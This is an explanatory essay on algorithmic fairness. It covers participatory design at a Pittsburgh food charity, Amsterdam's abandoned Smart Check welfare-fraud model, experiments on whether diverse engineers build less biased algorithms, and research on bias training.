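Each x is a factor, scaled from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight that the participant seems to give it. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time, 3 for poverty and 0 for everything else. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 scores −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. A distant one with a travel time of 0.6 and poverty of 0.8 scores −1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2, so her model ranks it higher. The program assumes that her answers follow these scores with some random error, so it can learn from her even if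 she sometimes contradicts herself.

The learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of a participant's choices on the 50 new pairs. People did not always prefer the more accurate model. One manager's learned model matched 90% of his answers and his handwritten rule matched only 76%, but he chose the rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

The program combines the rankings using the Borda count. With m options, the option ranked first by a model gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points across all models wins.

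### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
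| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread food more evenly than human dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. The simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers work under, so the gains in practice could be smaller. Choosing recipients at random spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement in equality may have come from no longer relying on dispatchers' habits. The simulation also didn't include an algorithm designed by the charity's staff alone, so it can't show how much the voting added.

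The effects on the people involved are easier to attribute to the process. Participants said they trusted the algorithm and the charity more because several groups had shaped the rule. Staff found that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave a recipient's need just as much weight.

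### When stakeholders disagree about what is fair

Because each participant had a model, Lee and colleagues could see where people disagreed. In every group's average model, distance was among the top three factors and greater need counted in an organisation's favour. But staff gave far more weight to travel time and to how long an organisation had waited, while donors, recipients and volunteers weighted most factors about equally. Participants were also split over whether larger or smaller organisations should come first.

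Most participants accepted these differences, and some were pleased by them. But one volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to food, trusted the charity less when she saw how little weight the staff gave these factors. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because people had built it together.

When a vote settles such differences, its rules can decide the result. All but one participant thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Suppose there are three possible recipients. A is close by, B is further away, and C is in a much poorer area. Suppose also that the members of each group agree with each other and rank the recipients as follows.

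| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C | A | B |
| Volunteers | 19 | C | B | A |
| Donors | 11 | C | A | B |

A wins with 127 points (46 × 2 + 24 + 11), ahead of C with 108 and B with 65, although 54 of the 100 votes put C first. C would win under a simple majority vote, and also under the Borda count if each group had 25 votes. So someone has to choose the voting rule and the weights before stakeholders can settle anything by voting.

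Costanza-Chock would also object to the list of voters. A design justice project might consult everyone with an interest, but it would then follow the lead of organisations that represent the people most at risk. In Pittsburgh, those are the people who eat the food, and none of them had a vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where the food comes from and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

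People can disagree about what fairness means as well as how to weigh the factors. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research on dividing up tasks, in which some groups wanted random allocation because it treats everyone alike. Others wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences to a similar degree, and others also wanted everyone to work for a similar length of time. A Borda count can only rank the options it is given. Supporters of deliberation want people to discuss the options first, because they may learn something and change their minds. Lee and colleagues think discussion may be necessary where opinion is polarised, which it was not in Pittsburgh.

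### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Opinion was much more divided in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, examined the model with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Their story is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests behind it. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so city officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

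Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm had helped select them, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's screening. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people and find more real errors, and they expected it to save €2.4 million a year.

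They took many precautions. They chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

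The training label was weaker. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which applications were "investigation worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### The council's objections

In autumn 2021 city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. Two more meetings followed. The council's comments led the city to cut the number of inputs and to drop some that could introduce bias, including age.

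The members still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports their concern. About 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent, so a model that flagged 70 and caught all 30 would still send investigators after 40 people who had committed no fraud, though some of them might have made honest mistakes.

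The city went ahead with the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system.

### Bias before and after the correction

Officials decided that the burden of needless investigations should fall equally on different groups. They therefore measured the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Other measures were available, and the results for the first model show that they did not all lead to the same conclusion.

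| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch ones. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were instead biased against Dutch applicants and women.

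The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared by the city's measure.

Other differences grew, including the gap in how often flags were mistaken and the disadvantage of full-time parents. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, warned that a model that is fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

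### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but found the reversal in bias harder to explain.

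The team wanted about one more year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Expertise and measurement were only partly effective here. The tests exposed bias in the first model and again in the pilot, and the city acted on the results. But expert approval did not mean the model would work, and a correction that succeeded on old applications failed on new ones.

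Consultation changed the model's inputs but not the decision to build it. Twenty months after the council asked the city to stop, the project ended because an elected politician could not defend the results. A veto would have saved most of that time and some of the money. But the city might then never have measured its caseworkers' bias. It has since gone back to relying on them and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

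The council and the city also disagreed about which problem to solve. Anke van der Vliet, a council member and long-standing campaigner, said that her group had always considered the old system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Improving Smart Check's error rates would not have met these objections.

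### Criticisms from within the movement

Many supporters of participation criticise how builders practise it. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 published research projects that used participatory methods to design AI. All 80 let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its inputs or decision thresholds, and none let them decide against using AI. Of the 68 projects that asked for people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. These researchers chose to write about participation, so ordinary commercial projects may well involve people less.

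Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. The interviewees blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets. One described talking "to a bunch of people" and calling it "human-centered design" without giving them any real power.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misleading use of such exercises "participation-washing". They also point out that millions of people already take part in AI without pay, often unknowingly. Photographers' pictures end up in training data, and web users label images when they prove they are not robots. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out, and pay those who do this work. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour.

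Birhane and colleagues add that an invitation to participate always leaves someone out, usually the worst-off people, who may lack the time, literacy or contacts to join. The Pittsburgh project recruited volunteers by email, and all but one of its participants were white. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project leaders picked the participants. Amsterdam's council had 15 members, and the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients may not all have shared its views.

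Participation is also hard to scale, as Sloane and colleagues note. A company makes money by selling the same product in many places, but participants can speak only for their own area. 412 Food Rescue was already expanding to other cities, including San Francisco. If it used the same algorithm there, it would apply the priorities of 23 sets of participants in Pittsburgh to people who had never voted on them.

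Even a representative panel might not be the right body to decide. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation cannot replace democratic government, especially where the state uses force or punishment. Welfare recipients have the most to lose from a fraud check, but other residents pay for the benefits and have an interest in how the city guards against fraud, which is an argument against giving recipients alone a veto. This does not excuse how Amsterdam proceeded, because its elected council had little say either. Council members learned of the pilot in March 2023, after years of work, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

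## Does the identity of the builders change the algorithm?

If diverse teams build fairer algorithms, different people given the same task should produce different results. Researchers can measure that difference, but few have tried. One large experiment compared algorithms written by several hundred engineers, and a much smaller one compared the product features that pairs of students chose. Other evidence comes from surveys and interviews about what practitioners notice, and from general research on teams.

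### One task for 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then ran their algorithm on 20,000 people who were not in the training data. These people had all taken the test as part of an OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare the 8.2 million predictions with real scores.

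Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience, though 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other 60 were freelancers who averaged nearly four years of experience. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) planned to hire 200 developers when they registered the study as *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*, so the final sample contains fewer working professionals than they intended.

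The researchers assigned the engineers to four groups at random.

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data | A sample skewed against women | None |
| Representative data | A sample without the skew | None |
| Reminder | The skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | The skewed sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples |

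Cowgill and Dell'Acqua call the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If such a sample contains mostly men with high scores and women with low ones, an algorithm trained on it will exaggerate the difference between men and women and underestimate women who are good at maths. The researchers tested every algorithm on people chosen without this skew, because companies often train a model on whatever data they have and then use it on everyone.

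The researchers also randomly varied the rewards within each group. Students had to reach one of two levels of accuracy to pass, and those who passed could earn extra credit at one of two rates. This let the researchers test whether engineers build less biased algorithms when they have more reason to be accurate.

To check for discrimination directly, the researchers had each algorithm score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm predicts 280 points for a man and 265 for a woman with the same record, gender alone accounts for the 15-point gap. The method resembles Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, but here the researchers could change gender itself instead of signaling it with a first name.

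### How much the data mattered

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who received the representative sample wrote less biased algorithms, and they also worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. For example, if better data reduced an algorithm's bias by nine points, six would come from the data and three from the engineer's additional work. They suggest that engineers are willing to work longer with good data because each hour achieves more.

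This supports spending money on data and incentives before changing who does the work. It also makes it hard to divide the blame neatly between data and programmers. In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on Cowgill's talk about the experiment, Paula Klein (2020) wrote that both affected the results, because data, effort and incentives reinforce each other.

The researchers chose how skewed to make the biased sample, and a milder skew would have made the data look less important. The experiment therefore shows that a realistic fault in the data can matter more than the differences among these engineers, but it doesn't show how much of the bias in algorithms generally comes from data.

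The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance (how widely they scatter) rather than their bias (how far off they are on average). Suppose a woman's true score is 270 and three engineers' algorithms predict 240, 260 and 280. The average prediction, 260, is 10 points too low. If a reminder leads the engineers to work more carefully, their algorithms might predict 255, 260 and 265. The worst errors are smaller, but the average is still 10 points too low.

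Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced the bias in their algorithms, but most recipients did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the guidance may have been better engineers to begin with, so their success does not show what would happen if everyone understood it.

### Women, minorities and people with low implicit bias

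Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which measures how much faster a person links careers with men than with women. Engineers whose results suggested little implicit bias did not write less biased code either.

How much this tells us depends on how many people were in each group. The engineers were 71% male and 29% female. By race, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and only about 5% Black or Latino. A standard rule of thumb gives the smallest difference between two groups that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting:

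smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and the result is in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. With about 116 women and 284 men, the result is 0.31. A difference of that size would mean that the average woman wrote less biased code than about 62% of men. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an advantage that large, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

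With about 20 Black or Latino engineers and 380 others, the smallest detectable difference is 0.64 standard deviations. For the experiment to detect a difference, the average Black or Latino engineer would have had to write less biased code than about 74% of the others. Each of the four groups also had only about five of these engineers, so the experiment provides very little evidence about them.

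The kind of bias matters too. The researchers skewed the data against women and changed only gender in the audit. A Black engineer might be no better than a White engineer at noticing that a sample underrates women, but more likely to notice that a sample underrates Black people. The result for female engineers is more informative because the data misrepresented their own group.

### When two people make different mistakes

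Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage of a mixed group. Engineers from the same demographic group, particularly the same gender, tended to make similar errors. If one man's algorithm overestimated a person's score, another man's probably did too. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore gave more accurate results than averaging two men's.

The reason is a general fact about averages. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and the errors of each have a variance of 100. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of their average is:

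(100 + 100 + 2 × ρ × 100) ÷ 4 = 50 × (1 + ρ)

If the errors correlate at 0.8, averaging reduces the variance from 100 to 90. If they correlate at only 0.4, it falls to 70. Adding more people who make similar mistakes does not make up for this. The average of 100 algorithms whose errors all correlate at 0.8 still has a variance of just over 80, which is worse than the average of two that correlate at 0.4. (These correlations are invented to show the effect.)

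However, averaging does not remove a bias that both algorithms share. If each underestimates women by 5 points, so does their average, whether the errors correlate at 0.8 or 0.4. Statisticians often combine the two kinds of error by adding the square of the bias to the variance:

| | Variance | Bias | Total error (variance + bias²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 100 | 5 points too low | 125 |
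| Average of two, errors correlate at 0.8 | 90 | 5 points too low | 115 |
| Average of two, errors correlate at 0.4 | 70 | 5 points too low | 95 |

Biases in opposite directions would partly cancel out. But Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women's algorithms were less biased than men's, so there is no reason to expect a man and a woman to have less bias on average than two men.

Similar errors are easy to mistake for larger ones. VentureBeat misread the experiment as showing that white men were the worst at reducing bias, and had to correct the headline and text of its article. The corrected article still concludes that diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases", although the experiment showed only that mixing engineers improves accuracy.

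To get this benefit, a company would also have to average algorithms that people had built separately, as the researchers did. Most teams instead build one model together, and a man and a woman who do so may settle on his approach, on hers or on something neither would have tried alone. The experiment doesn't show which is most likely, because none of the engineers worked together.

### What the engineers could not decide

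Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that the experiment left little room for diversity to help. They expect diversity to help in two ways, by combining what different people know and by making people share and question information more carefully. The engineers worked alone, so the second was impossible.

The engineers also had few chances to use special knowledge. The researchers had already chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs, and the measure of success (average squared error), and they had disguised the names of the inputs. So an engineer who knew, for example, that women in some countries had been steered away from maths at school could not have used that knowledge to decide which inputs to distrust.

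Diversity may matter more when a team decides what the algorithm is for. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite research suggesting that how well people can imagine a decision's consequences depends partly on their identity and social role. They also mention two online studies of people who made decisions with an algorithm's help. Participants' gender affected their predictions of whether someone would reoffend in one study and whom they chose to hire in the other. Those tasks required judgement about people, whereas Cowgill's engineers mostly had to make a technical prediction as accurate as possible.

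The experiment also did not test the choice of label, which was the main fault in the health-cost algorithm. The maths test measured what the engineers were supposed to predict, so they could not make that mistake or correct it. Even a perfect result for diverse engineers would not have shown that they would choose a better label.

But the reply also limits the case for diversity. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge that many engineers do work on problems that other people have defined. A company that hires more women for such jobs should not expect fairer algorithms unless it also changes who chooses the labels and inputs.

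The reply doesn't account for the correlated errors, which offer some support for Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's own theory. Combining knowledge helps only if people from different groups approach a problem differently. Men and women seem to have done so here, even on a narrow task with disguised inputs. Nobody knows whether the difference would grow on a more open task, or whether it would make the algorithm fairer as well as more accurate.

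### Twenty-seven pairs of students

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) studied people working together at an earlier stage of development, when a team decides what to build. The researchers paired 54 software students at random and asked each pair to imagine that a bank was planning an AI system to assess loan applications. The pairs had about an hour to discuss 24 possible features and rate each from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build as a high priority).

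Three reviewers from different disciplines had sorted the features in advance. Eight would make the system fairer, such as considering other evidence about customers with little credit history. Eight could cause discrimination, such as flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The other eight, such as automating document checks, had no particular effect on fairness.

After the task, the students privately answered questions about their gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and social background. The researchers compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student was LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or another sexual or gender minority) with the other 14, in which both students were heterosexual.

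| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features promoted (rated 4), out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Harmful features rejected (rated 1), out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness score (the sum of the two rows above) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Mistakes (fair features rated 1 or harmful ones rated 4) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs each rejected about one more harmful feature but promoted fewer fair ones. Magalhães and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to harm and more careful thought about fair features. Alternatively, the diverse pairs may have given lower ratings in general, which would also produce more rejections and fewer promotions. The ratings of the eight neutral features could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers do not report them.

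The overall advantage is very small. The 13 diverse pairs made 90 decisions that counted towards the fairness score. At the other pairs' rate, they would have made between 84 and 85. One pair scoring 13 instead of 7 could account for the whole difference. The researchers did not run a statistical test because the sample was small, although they describe the difference in mistakes as "not statistically significant". By the rule of thumb above, groups of 13 and 14 can reliably reveal only very large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

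The difference in mistakes is even less certain. Each pair rated 16 features that were either fair or harmful, so the 14 heterosexual pairs should have produced 224 ratings, but the published averages imply 225. For the diverse pairs, they imply 207 instead of 208. If someone counted one mistake by a diverse pair in the wrong group, the correct averages would be 2.23 mistakes for the diverse pairs and 2.21 for the heterosexual pairs, and the diverse pairs would lose their advantage.

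After the task, the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because it divided them into two groups of similar size. They had good reason not to ask about it beforehand, since students might not have wanted to reveal it. But the two groups could also have differed in gender, race or work experience, and any of these might explain the results. Students also may not have known their partner's orientation, in which case it could not have changed how they spoke to each other.

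In their written explanations, diverse pairs more often mentioned inclusion and described debating their choices, while the other pairs paid more attention to the project's value and to balancing profit with social concerns. But one diverse pair wanted to reduce the bank's risks and increase its profit, and one heterosexual pair wanted to respect human rights and keep prejudice out of the system.

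The title *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* is not warranted. The experiment examined only one kind of diversity, nobody built any software, and the results do not show that diversity caused the small difference in scores. Still, the results give a reason to run a larger experiment on how teams choose features, particularly on whether diverse teams are quicker to reject harmful ones. Magalhães and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they do not claim its results apply to a wider population.

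### Who reports a problem

Builders have to notice a problem before they can correct it, so it would matter if some groups noticed more problems than others. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software workers, including developers, data scientists and testers. Of these, 123 (57%) said their employer's software raised at least some ethical issues. Among those who answered a further question, 38% said they had been asked to work on software they considered unethical.

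Olson and colleagues conclude that people from marginalised groups, including women, people of colour and disabled people, report such issues more often. In their tests, they found significant differences by gender, nationality, country of residence, social class and experience. They do not list race or disability among the significant differences for this question.

The survey sample also makes it hard to separate the effects of these traits. White men from the Global North (richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America) made up 29% of respondents and Black women from the Global South made up 28%, so a difference between these groups could come from gender, race, country or the kind of company people work for. Olson and colleagues recognise this and ran further tests on combinations of traits. The clearest differences were again between men from the North and women from the South.

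Differences between workplaces may explain part of the result. Women and Black respondents were more likely to say that their employer had discussed ethics when they joined, and that it considered how new features would affect different groups. Among people who had reported ethical issues, women were more likely than men to feel that colleagues valued their opinions, and Black respondents were more likely than White ones to say that their feedback had changed the product. If employers in some countries talk about ethics more, their staff may learn to notice more problems, regardless of who they are.

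Most of the problems were not about algorithms treating groups unequally. When people described the issues in their own words, a quarter of the responses concerned privacy. Accessibility for disabled users came next, at 12%, followed by accountability, transparency and the environment. No other topic had more than five responses. The survey therefore gives some evidence that background affects who raises concerns about software, but much less that it affects who notices an unfair algorithm.

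### A designer looks at hospital data

In *Who Cares About Fairness*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Biedma Nunez (2022) watched 30 people examine medical datasets that contained deliberate faults, including missing values, duplicate records and groups of very unequal size. The participants came from 16 countries and included students, researchers and people working in industry. Each explained what they would do with the data. In one task, a hospital wanted to predict which diabetic patients would return within 30 days. In the other, an insurer wanted to predict who would need a lot of health care.

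People without a computing background tended to explore the data differently. One participant, trained in industrial design, would have begun by "talking to people rather than looking at the data", to learn how hospitals already made such predictions. That could reveal a poor label, which is hard to see in the data alone. But this approach comes from training in another discipline, so a diverse team of computer scientists might not think of it.

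Other participants pointed out the risk of hiring people without enough technical training. One said a former employer had paid large sums to data scientists who did not know how to split data into training and test sets. A team could avoid this risk by combining disciplines. Of the 30 participants, 26 wanted to work closely with clients or experts in the field when exploring data.

Biedma Nunez found that the largest differences were between people in universities and people in industry. Those in industry were more concerned with regulations and with explaining their work to colleagues who could not code. People with long experience in industry wanted training data to match the population that would use the product, while some others wanted equal numbers from each group. Four participants had studied ethics as part of their degrees, but they did not seem more alert to ethical problems.

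These are impressions from a small and varied sample. Only six participants were women, and the thesis does not report how many of the deliberate faults each group found. The researcher recruited most participants through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews suggest that a person's discipline and employer can shape how they look for problems, but they cannot show that these matter more than gender or race.

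### What research on other teams can add

Many more studies examine diverse teams in other kinds of work, and the reviews that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga summarised in 2021 found mixed effects on performance. The effects were mixed even for differences in how people think, though less so than for differences in gender or race. An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions, as it would if diversity improved half of all teams and harmed the other half by the same amount.

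Individual studies support some of the hoped-for benefits. One review found that diverse groups in organisations considered more and better ideas. Another study found that work by mixed-gender scientific teams received more citations, which the study treated as a sign of quality.

However, a team can perform well and still build an unfair algorithm. A team asked to predict medical spending would perform well if its predictions were accurate, even if the resulting program passed over sick Black patients. Better teamwork might even make such an algorithm more convincing to buyers. Research on performance can help predict when a diverse team will do its task well, but diversity's effect on fairness depends on whether that task includes questioning the goal.

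### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would let teams make the choices that Cowgill's engineers could not. Researchers could ask each team to build an algorithm that helps a health system choose patients for extra nursing care. The records would include several possible labels, such as spending, emergency visits and chronic conditions. They would also contain too few patients from one region and an input that closely tracks race. The researchers would withhold a separate measure of each patient's health and use it to count how many sick people from each group the algorithm misses.

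Half the teams would receive this open task, and the other half would receive the same records with the label, inputs and measure of success already chosen. If Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are right, diverse teams should have a larger advantage on the open task. If diverse teams do no better on either task, the case for using diversity to make algorithms fairer would be much weaker.

The researchers would need all-White, all-Black and mixed teams. If they compared only mixed teams with all-White ones, they could not tell whether any benefit came from the mixture or from having Black members. If all-Black teams did at least as well as mixed ones, the benefit would probably come from what Black members knew and not from the mixture.

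Researchers can randomly assign people to teams, even though they can't randomly assign race. They would first have each participant complete a smaller task alone and take a test on unequal access to health care. They could then form teams with similar skills, experience and knowledge of discrimination, so that these factors would be less likely to explain a difference between teams. Another set of all-White teams could receive a briefing on unequal access. If their results matched those of the mixed teams, this would show that expertise can have the same effect as diversity, at least on this task.

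Each person could also build an algorithm alone, and the researchers could average these to imitate a team whose members never speak. Comparing real teams with these averages would show whether discussion improved the algorithms. If it made them worse, a company might do better to have people work separately and combine the results.

Such an experiment would need about 3,000 people, not counting the teams that receive a briefing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of team, researchers need about 63 teams of each kind. To detect a difference of the same size between diversity's effect on the open task and its effect on the fixed task, they need about 125 teams for each combination of team and task. Three kinds of team and two versions of the task make six combinations, or 750 teams of four people.

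The experiment would need about 1,000 Black participants for the all-Black teams and several hundred more for the mixed teams. Cowgill and colleagues had about 20 Black or Latino engineers. Several universities could recruit enough participants over a few years by setting the same task in their courses, much as Cowgill and colleagues used two rounds of the bootcamp. They would still need to repeat the experiment with working professionals, who have more experience of questioning a client's goals and more to lose by doing so.

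## Does training or a written method change what people build?

A company that cannot quickly change who its builders are can still try to change what they know and do. People use the word "training" for three ways of doing this:

- Raising awareness: telling builders that algorithms can discriminate and that preventing this is part of their job.
- Teaching how discrimination works: explaining, for example, why a postcode carries information about past lending.
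- Teaching a procedure: giving builders steps to follow, such as comparing refusal rates between groups before release.

In the experiment on 400 engineers, reminding them that algorithms can be biased did little to reduce bias. Written guidance on skewed samples helped only the engineers who understood it. Racial literacy training mostly teaches how discrimination works, and its advocates report no trial of it with people who build software.

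### An appeal to responsibility

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, tested awareness alone. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States for a five-minute online survey and randomly gave each of them one of two short texts about what "leading experts" believe. The low-responsibility text described programming as a technical job. It said that specialised teams, companies and governments were responsible for fairness, and that autonomous systems would eventually be responsible for their own decisions. The high-responsibility text said that programmers share the duty to prevent bias, because people design these systems. Neither text explained how bias arises or how to correct it.

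The programmers then rated nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average rating was 4.72 after the low-responsibility text and 5.36 after the other. The researchers also measured how strongly each programmer supported equality between social groups, and split the sample at the median.

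| Support for group equality | Intention to correct bias after the low-responsibility text | After the high-responsibility text |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| Lower | 3.71 | 5.02 |

The choice of text made almost no difference to programmers who already favoured equality, but a large difference to the others. This is encouraging for an employer, because these were the programmers who cared least.

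However, nobody in the experiment read a neutral text, so we cannot tell whether one text raised intentions or the other lowered them. If most of the difference came from the low-responsibility text, the lesson for managers is to stop telling programmers that fairness is someone else's job, and training might add little. The programmers had also just read what experts supposedly think, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected.

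More importantly, Román Almánzar and colleagues measured intentions and did not ask anyone to write code. A programmer who intends to correct bias could still train a model on medical spending without seeing the fault. Her intention would matter more once she had noticed it and had to decide whether to spend a week fixing it.

### How long the effects of bias training last

Psychologists have tested many ways to reduce prejudice, and their results give little reason to expect a short session to change behaviour. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (2016), Calvin Lai and colleagues tried nine brief exercises on more than 6,000 people. All nine reduced implicit racial bias immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

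Even a lasting change in test scores might not affect what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), by Patrick Forscher and colleagues, combined 492 studies. It found that exercises could change scores on implicit tests, usually by a small amount, but found no sign that these changes led to changes in behaviour. *Prejudice Reduction* (2021), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues, reviewed 418 experiments. Most had tested brief, inexpensive exercises whose long-term effects remain unclear. The review also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make the exercises look more effective than they are.

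In an experiment for *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2019), Edward Chang and colleagues gave employees of a global company a short online course and tracked their decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. The course improved attitudes but not behaviour in groups that had been less supportive of women, and it changed some behaviour in groups that were already very supportive. If programmers respond similarly, those whose stated intentions rose most in the survey by Román Almánzar and colleagues might be the least likely to act on them.

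These studies mainly concern how people judge and treat each other, so they are weaker evidence about code. A skewed sample or a bad label can cause a fault in code even when the programmer isn't prejudiced. Training that permanently removed a programmer's prejudice would not fix those faults.

### What builders learn at work and at university

Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, studied the training that builders get. They interviewed 16 people who work on AI products and 24 who had created lessons or other resources for such workers, across 16 organisations. Some employers required a course, but many of the practitioners had learned from colleagues and taught themselves from company guides, research papers, social media and books such as Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*.

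Practitioners who taught themselves worried about which sources to trust, and what they read depended partly on whom they followed online. They also needed some knowledge before they could search. One interviewee pointed out that a new employee might not know that the company had renamed its "fairness" work "responsible AI".

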